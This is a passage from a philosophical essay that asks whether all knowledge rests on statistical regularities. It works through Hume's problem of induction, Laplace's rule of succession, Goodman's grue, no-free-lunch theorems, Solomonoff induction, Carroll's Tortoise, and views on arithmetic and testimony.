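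### When there is nothing more to say

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that reasons run out sooner than philosophers tend to assume, even for following a simple instruction. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil writes the correct numbers up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is still going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil could misunderstand the new explanation too. A teacher asked to justify writing 1,002 will soon run out of reasons and be inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

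A chain of questions about what a rule *means* also ends. "Start from the exit" works as advice because people who hear it put their pencil on the exit and trace corridors as they normally would. No list of instructions could rule out every misreading, which is one reason any written procedure has primitive steps.

In *On Certainty*, notes published after his death, Wittgenstein compares some convictions to the hinges on which a door turns. People can question other things only because they leave these convictions in place. This describes ordinary life well, since someone who doubted all their memories couldn't even test the maze tip. But it is less clear how to criticise people with different hinges. Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist, and suggests that when the two groups run out of reasons, they turn to persuasion.

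Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, is less willing to stop asking. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) begins with the question of why one believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, and soon arrives at Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. If we trust the razor because it has worked before, why should it work tomorrow? Yudkowsky answers that people should examine the principle with the best methods they have, including the principle itself, because they have no other mind to examine it with. They can ask how well it has worked, and whether the world looks like one in which it would work.

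Yudkowsky admits that this is circular, but he thinks it differs from simply declaring a belief beyond question. The maze tip suggests a possible difference. Someone who used past experience to examine the tip could discover that it fails on well-designed mazes and replace it with a better one. Saying "the tip is right because the tip is right" is a worse kind of circular reasoning because it can't reveal such a failure.

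But leaving room for bad news isn't enough. Yudkowsky imagines minds that believe that if something has happened often, it will stop happening. When someone points out that this principle has always failed them, they take the failures as a sign that it will work next time. They test the principle by its own standards, and it passes. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would convert them. One sympathetic reader noted that the essay gives no general test for telling good circles from bad ones. The essay seems better as advice for people who already learn from experience than as an answer to people who doubt that they should.

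### What understanding a rule requires

The commenter who raised chess left open whether understanding a rule means seeing how it could help or only seeing that it does no harm. The least demanding standard would be that a person can follow the rule.

A child can follow the rule "start from the exit", and anyone who knows the rule can predict where the child's pencil will go, so it meets the definition of an interpretable procedure. The chess rule about the a-pawn and the two knights also meets it, as would a rule to start every maze from whichever end is nearer a window. If being able to follow a rule is enough, then people can understand a program and know what it will do without knowing whether that is a good idea.

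Knowing how a rule could help gives people some idea of when to stop using it. Someone who has heard about the dead ends would check both ends of an unfamiliar maze, and wouldn't expect the tip to help in a maze generated at random by a computer. But a plausible explanation can be wrong even if the rule is right, as when medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose. Apollo13's tactic had three plausible explanations, and someone who settled on the wrong one would use it at the wrong time. The usefulness of this standard therefore depends on the evidence for the explanation.

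People can sometimes tell that a rule is harmless without such an explanation. The example maze has 3 × 20 + 5 × 6 = 90 squares off the right path, so a solver who marks dead ends and never enters one twice will explore at most 90 unnecessary squares, whichever end they start from. They can also check their answer by tracing the finished route, so they won't end up with a wrong one. Anyone could therefore let a friend use the tip without knowing why, or even whether, it works.

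But the tip depends on the marks and the final check to be harmless. In a medical program, a rule that chooses the wrong drug may harm the patient before anyone can check the result. Rules that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. "When you get stuck, start again from the other end" does little harm to a careful solver, and "rub out your marks before you start again" does little harm to someone who starts again only once. A solver who follows both could forget every dead end they had found, get stuck in the same places, and keep switching ends without ever finishing.

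## Tomorrow's sunrise: whether all knowledge rests on statistical regularities

The why-questions about the maze tip ended with a record of past mazes. Skalse thinks every such chain of questions ends similarly, because all knowledge rests in some way on statistical regularities. The belief that the sun will rise tomorrow seems to be a clear example. Few beliefs about the future are more certain, and the obvious reason for holding it is that the sun has always risen before.

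In 1748, Hume asked in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* what makes this a good reason. He thought all reasoning concerns either relations between ideas or matters of fact. Anyone can work out by thought alone that three times five is half of thirty, because denying it leads to a contradiction. Supposing that the sun won't rise tomorrow leads to no contradiction, so we can't rule it out by logic alone.

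That leaves arguments from experience, which are circular. The fact that the sun has always risen shows that it will rise tomorrow only if the future resembles the past. The future has always resembled the past so far, but that tells us about tomorrow only if past experience is a guide to tomorrow, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Hume was confident that the sun would rise ("As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point"), but he denied that an argument produces this expectation. A child who has touched one candle flame avoids all candles, and if justifying this takes an intricate argument, the child can't have been using it.

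This is already a problem for Skalse's premise. The regularity consists entirely of past sunrises, so people need a further assumption to predict tomorrow's.

### Laplace's odds

Mathematicians soon tried to say how strongly a run of successes supports the next one. The best-known answer is Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*, whose history Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces. Suppose the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, whatever happened on other days, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with. For a given p, the chance of m sunrises in a row is pᵐ. Averaging over all values of p gives

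∫₀¹ pᵐ dp = 1/(m + 1).

In the same way, the chance of m + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(m + 2). Dividing this by the chance of m in a row gives the probability of another sunrise after m of them:

(1/(m + 2)) / (1/(m + 1)) = (m + 1)/(m + 2).

After ten sunrises in ten days, the probability of an eleventh is therefore 11/12. Laplace took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 on the sun rising again.

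The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. The choice of those two days doesn't come from the record. Someone more pessimistic could instead add one day with a sunrise and nine without. After the same ten sunrises, they would get (1 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 11/20.

| Starting assumption | Before any days | After 10 sunrises in 10 days | After 1,000 in 1,000 |
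|---|---|---|---|
| One imaginary success, one failure (Laplace) | 50% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| One imaginary success, nine failures | 10% | 55% | 99.1% |
| Every sequence of days equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who starts by treating all sequences as equally likely, as in the last row, never learns anything from the data, although that assumption may sound the most open-minded. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven days, only two begin with ten sunrises. One ends with another sunrise and the other doesn't, so the eleventh day is a toss-up. After a thousand sunrises, the next day is still a toss-up. Data therefore can't determine a prediction without a starting assumption, and two assumptions that both sound neutral can give very different predictions.

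The first two rows do converge, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why. Suppose someone thinks the order of successes and failures makes no difference to how likely a sequence is. After enough trials, they must expect future frequencies to be close to past ones, almost whatever else they believed. The person in the last row is an exception because they were certain from the start that the sun would rise on half of all days in the long run. Zabell considers de Finetti's result a profound achievement and a solution to Hume's problem. It does explain how people with different starting points come to agree. But anyone who treats tomorrow as interchangeable with past days has already assumed that tomorrow will be like them, and Hume wanted to know what justifies that assumption.

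Some of the ridicule of Laplace's odds is unfair, because *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902) immediately adds that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. If we had only the tally of past sunrises, the rule would give just a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. People who know that the Earth rotates are far more confident. Their confidence comes mostly from mechanics, which rests on observations of pendulums, planets and much else. So if the belief is grounded in regularities, it is grounded in a great many of them through a theory, rather than in a simple pattern of the form "when A, usually B".

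### Green and grue

People who agree that the future will resemble the past still have to decide in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* to make this point. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" implies that the next emerald to come out of a mine will be green. "All emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue. The two generalisations have exactly the same record of success. (No emerald has to change colour for the second to be true. The ones still in the ground would just have to be blue.)

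Whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition does. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which means blue if observed before now and otherwise green. They would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue if observed before now and otherwise bleen.

Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it successfully in far more predictions. That describes which words people trust, but it is hard to see how it could justify their trust. The word's past success is one more regularity, and we would still need a reason to expect it to continue.

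### Three bowls of oatmeal

Computer scientists have a general version of this problem, called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate it with predictions about oatmeal. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only what happened on the days before. The table shows how many mistakes three prediction rules make in each of the eight possible histories, if the last two rules predict "tasty" on the first day.

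| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible rules gets 12 of its 24 predictions wrong. A rule that expects patterns to continue does better in some histories and worse in others, but over all eight it does no better than a rule that expects them to break.

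This result depends on counting all eight histories equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that doing so amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, like the last row of the sunrise table, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. Even without it, every rule that uses only data fails in some situation where another such rule would have succeeded. This weaker result is enough to show that a learner needs assumptions its data did not supply.

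They also argue that people don't have to defend one grand assumption that nature is uniform. Many standard learning methods take a set of assumptions as an input alongside the data, and mathematicians can prove that such a method makes good use of whatever assumptions it receives. Ordinary reasoning seems to work this way too. Someone who predicts the oatmeal probably relies on facts about the cook. But those facts rest on more data, which also needed assumptions.

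### Evolution, simplicity and the best bet

Perhaps evolution supplied the assumptions, because animals that expected patterns to continue ate better than those that didn't, and people inherited the habit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, test this idea on imaginary creatures. Each has a built-in table that gives one of 19 responses to each of 19 signals. Every day the creatures all get the same signal, and only those whose response matches its number survive. After signals 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. If the original population contained all possible tables in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get a new signal right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

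Selection helps with new signals only if tables with a useful pattern were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think something like this was true of early life, because simple molecular machinery forms more easily than complicated machinery. So evolution may well explain why people expect the sun to rise. But it worked on a bias that it didn't create, and its successes are all in the past, so they can't justify the expectation without the circular reasoning Hume identified.

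Others appeal to simplicity. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the method averages the programs' predictions using these weights. Let 1 stand for a sunrise. Suppose a program that prints 1 forever takes 20 bits, while one that prints 1 until today and 0 from tomorrow takes 40, because specifying the date takes extra bits. The first program then gets 2²⁰ times the weight of the second, or about a million times. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the predicted probability of another 1 approaches certainty as the run of 1s gets longer.

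A program's length, however, depends on the programming language. In a language with a very short command for "1 until today, then 0", the weights could be reversed, just as "green" is the complicated word for people who grew up with "grue". *Realism about the external world* gives the usual defence that switching languages changes the probability of any sequence by at most a fixed factor, however long the sequence is. But the factor can be enormous, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that this falls far short of showing that two languages lead to the same predictions. The agreement comes only in the long run, so it doesn't settle what to predict for tomorrow.

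Solomonoff's method also can't run on any computer, because no program can tell in general which other programs will ever produce an output. Its defenders usually suggest using an approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no approximation a computer can run behaves like the original in the long run, so the defence against the problem of language fails for any version that people could use.

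Ebtekar and colleagues respond by favouring programs that are short for someone who can already look up existing languages, data and anything else available to them, which makes simplicity relative rather than absolute. They prove that another predictor can do much better than theirs only if its code contains extra information about the outcome, as a gambler's program would if it included next year's results. This is a good reason not to regret using the method, but it doesn't show that its predictions will come true.

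Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that the no-free-lunch theorems contradict our experience by ignoring the structure of the world. We have experienced such structure so far, but Hume asked what justifies expecting it to continue.

Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted that nobody can show that induction will work, but argued that people should rely on it anyway. He compared us to a patient who will die without an operation, which may fail but is the only hope. If the proportion of days with a sunrise settles to some value in the long run, someone who keeps predicting the proportion observed so far will eventually get as close to that value as they like. If the proportion never settles, there is no value for any method to find, so they lose nothing by trying.

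But many other methods would also find the long-run proportion, including Laplace's rule and the rule with nine imaginary failures. Reichenbach's argument therefore doesn't settle whether someone who has seen ten sunrises should expect the next with a probability of 92% or 55%. The long run may also be longer than anyone has. If the sun rose for a billion days and then never again, the long-run proportion would be zero, but induction would approach that figure only long after the last sunrise.

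A summary with the same title, *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, describes a different version that Peter Lipton set out but didn't endorse. If some other method worked, such as consulting an oracle, people who use induction would notice its successes and adopt it. This makes induction look like a sensible bet for people who have to act, but it doesn't make the sunrise any more probable.

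### The Tortoise's notebook

Logic doesn't seem to be a collection of patterns in past cases. People don't need to check a lot of whales to accept that if all whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, then Moby is a mammal.

One might think that logic at least gives every step a complete justification. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, shows why it can't. Achilles has two premises:

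- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not yet that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. The Tortoise then asks why it must accept Z given A, B *and* C, so Achilles has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has nearly filled the notebook with a thousand and one steps.

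Achilles's mistake is to treat the rule for drawing a conclusion as one more thing to believe. However many premises people accept, they still have to infer the conclusion. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who thought that learning to infer is "learning to do something". Any written procedure for reasoning therefore includes inference as a basic step that further instructions can't replace.

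Regularities don't help Achilles either. He could tell the Tortoise that arguments of this form have led from true premises to true conclusions ten thousand times, but the Tortoise could write that down and still ask why it should accept Z this time. To get from the record to this case, the Tortoise would have to draw an inference. So people can't use a statistical regularity unless they are already willing to infer, and it is hard to see how that willingness could rest on regularities alone.

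### Whether arithmetic is about pebbles

Hume grouped arithmetic with logic. John Stuart Mill disagreed in *A System of Logic* (1843). He thought people learn that 2 + 1 = 3 from experience, for example by finding that they can always separate three pebbles into a pair and a single one. On this view, arithmetic is a set of very well-confirmed generalisations, and it seems necessary only because nobody has met an exception. If Mill was right, Skalse's premise applies to mathematics.

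The logician Gottlob Frege replied in 1884 that, on this view, 2 + 1 wouldn't be 3 if everything in the world were nailed down, because we couldn't separate the pebbles. People also don't treat arithmetic as something an exception could refute. When chemists found that a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less than two litres, they concluded that volumes don't always add up when liquids mix, not that 1 + 1 is sometimes less than 2.

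W. V. Quine offered a subtler empiricism in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the web, people can choose which belief to give up, and they usually choose one near the edge because that disturbs the rest least. Logic and arithmetic are near the centre, so chemists keep 1 + 1 = 2 and revise their beliefs about liquids. But Quine thought that no belief was immune from revision, and mentioned a proposal to change a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics. On his account, mathematics gets its support from the success of the whole web, including the sciences that use it.

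Quine's account fits how people behave much better than Mill's does, but it supports Skalse's view less. Quine thinks the support for arithmetic comes from how well a whole system of beliefs fits experience and how simple that system is, which is very different from a regularity of the form "when A, usually B".

Rationalists, who think reason can justify some beliefs without help from experience, also have an answer to Quine. Laurence BonJour argued in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that Quine's picture presupposes logic. An observation conflicts with a web of beliefs only if it contradicts something that follows from them. If the principle we use to recognize such conflicts is just another belief in the web, we could give up that principle and keep everything else, and no observation would ever force a change. BonJour concluded that people must sometimes be able to see directly, by thinking,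 that one claim follows from another.

Empiricists reply that this ability is mysterious and has led people into error. Frege adopted a principle about sets that seemed to him a law of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it led to a contradiction. Rationalists can answer that Russell found the error by reasoning, not by counting the principle's failures. I find BonJour's objection to Quine convincing, but it shows only that people need to rely on some inferences before they can learn from experience, not that a special insight makes those inferences trustworthy.

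Skalse did write "in some way", and regularities do affect how confident people should be in mathematical results. Someone who usually gets one in twenty long multiplications wrong should be less than certain of their latest answer. People who let a computer check a proof also rely on the computer's track record. But these regularities concern the person or the machine, and the product of two numbers would be the same even if everyone were bad at multiplying.

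### One look, and a letter from France

Suppose a tourist watches a platypus lay an egg and concludes that at least one mammal lays eggs. The tourist needs only this one observation, not a pattern in past cases. Skalse could say that the tourist relies on eyesight, which has usually been accurate. That may be true, but tourists don't keep a record of how often their eyes are right, and they would have to rely on their eyesight to read one.

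A single observation can also support a generalisation. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of a new compound once knows what to expect from every other pure sample. Yet Europeans had seen countless white swans before they found black ones in Australia. Mill asked why one case is sometimes enough when thousands of others are not, and thought that anyone who could answer would know more about logic than the wisest of the ancients. Part of the answer seems to be that chemists already know that pure samples of a compound are alike, and that birds of one species can differ in colour. This explanation does rely on regularities from other cases, so the melting point supports Skalse better than the egg does.

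Testimony is harder to classify. Hume gives the example of a man who believes his friend is in France because the friend has sent him a letter. Hume would justify the belief by experience, since such letters have usually been true. Laplace calculated that if twenty people pass on a story in turn, and each has a 9/10 chance of getting it right, the chance that they all do is 0.9²⁰, or less than 1/8.

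But hardly anybody has the statistics such a calculation needs. A child learns where she was born from her parents, long before she could check how reliable they are. If she checks later, she will probably look at a birth certificate, which is more testimony. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought in the 1760s that people have a natural tendency to believe what others tell them and would learn very little without it. He was surely right about the child. Her parents may be reliable, and a reliabilist would say this is enough for her to know where she was born. If so, her knowledge depends on a regularity she has never observed and couldn't cite as a reason.

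### How much of the premise Skalse needs

The premise, as Skalse states it, is too strong. Regularities support much of what people know, including most of what they know about the future, but never on their own. They also seem to play no part in justifying the step from A and B to Z.

All these cases are consistent with the weaker claim that justification relies somewhere on something that no argument justifies. In the sunrise case, this is the assumption that tomorrow will resemble the past in the respects we care about; in the Tortoise's case, the willingness to draw a conclusion; and in the child's case, trust in her parents. Rationalists and empiricists can both accept this claim, since BonJour's direct insight isn't the conclusion of an argument either. Infinitists would object that there is always another reason, but nobody has ever given the whole infinite series.

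Skalse needs only the weaker claim. He used the premise to answer people who won't accept a rule in a program until someone has answered every why-question about it. No belief meets that standard, so failing to meet it can't be a fair objection to a rule of the form "do X, because on average it works well". The stronger premise wouldn't make such a rule more trustworthy, because a regularity needs an added assumption before it supports a prediction.

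It could even mislead the people who read the program. Suppose one of its rules comes with the note "worked in ten cases out of ten". Readers can check the ten cases, but they can't tell from the note whether to expect success 92% or 55% of the time. To make that clear, the rule's author would also have to write down what they assumed before the first case and why they expect the next one to be similar.
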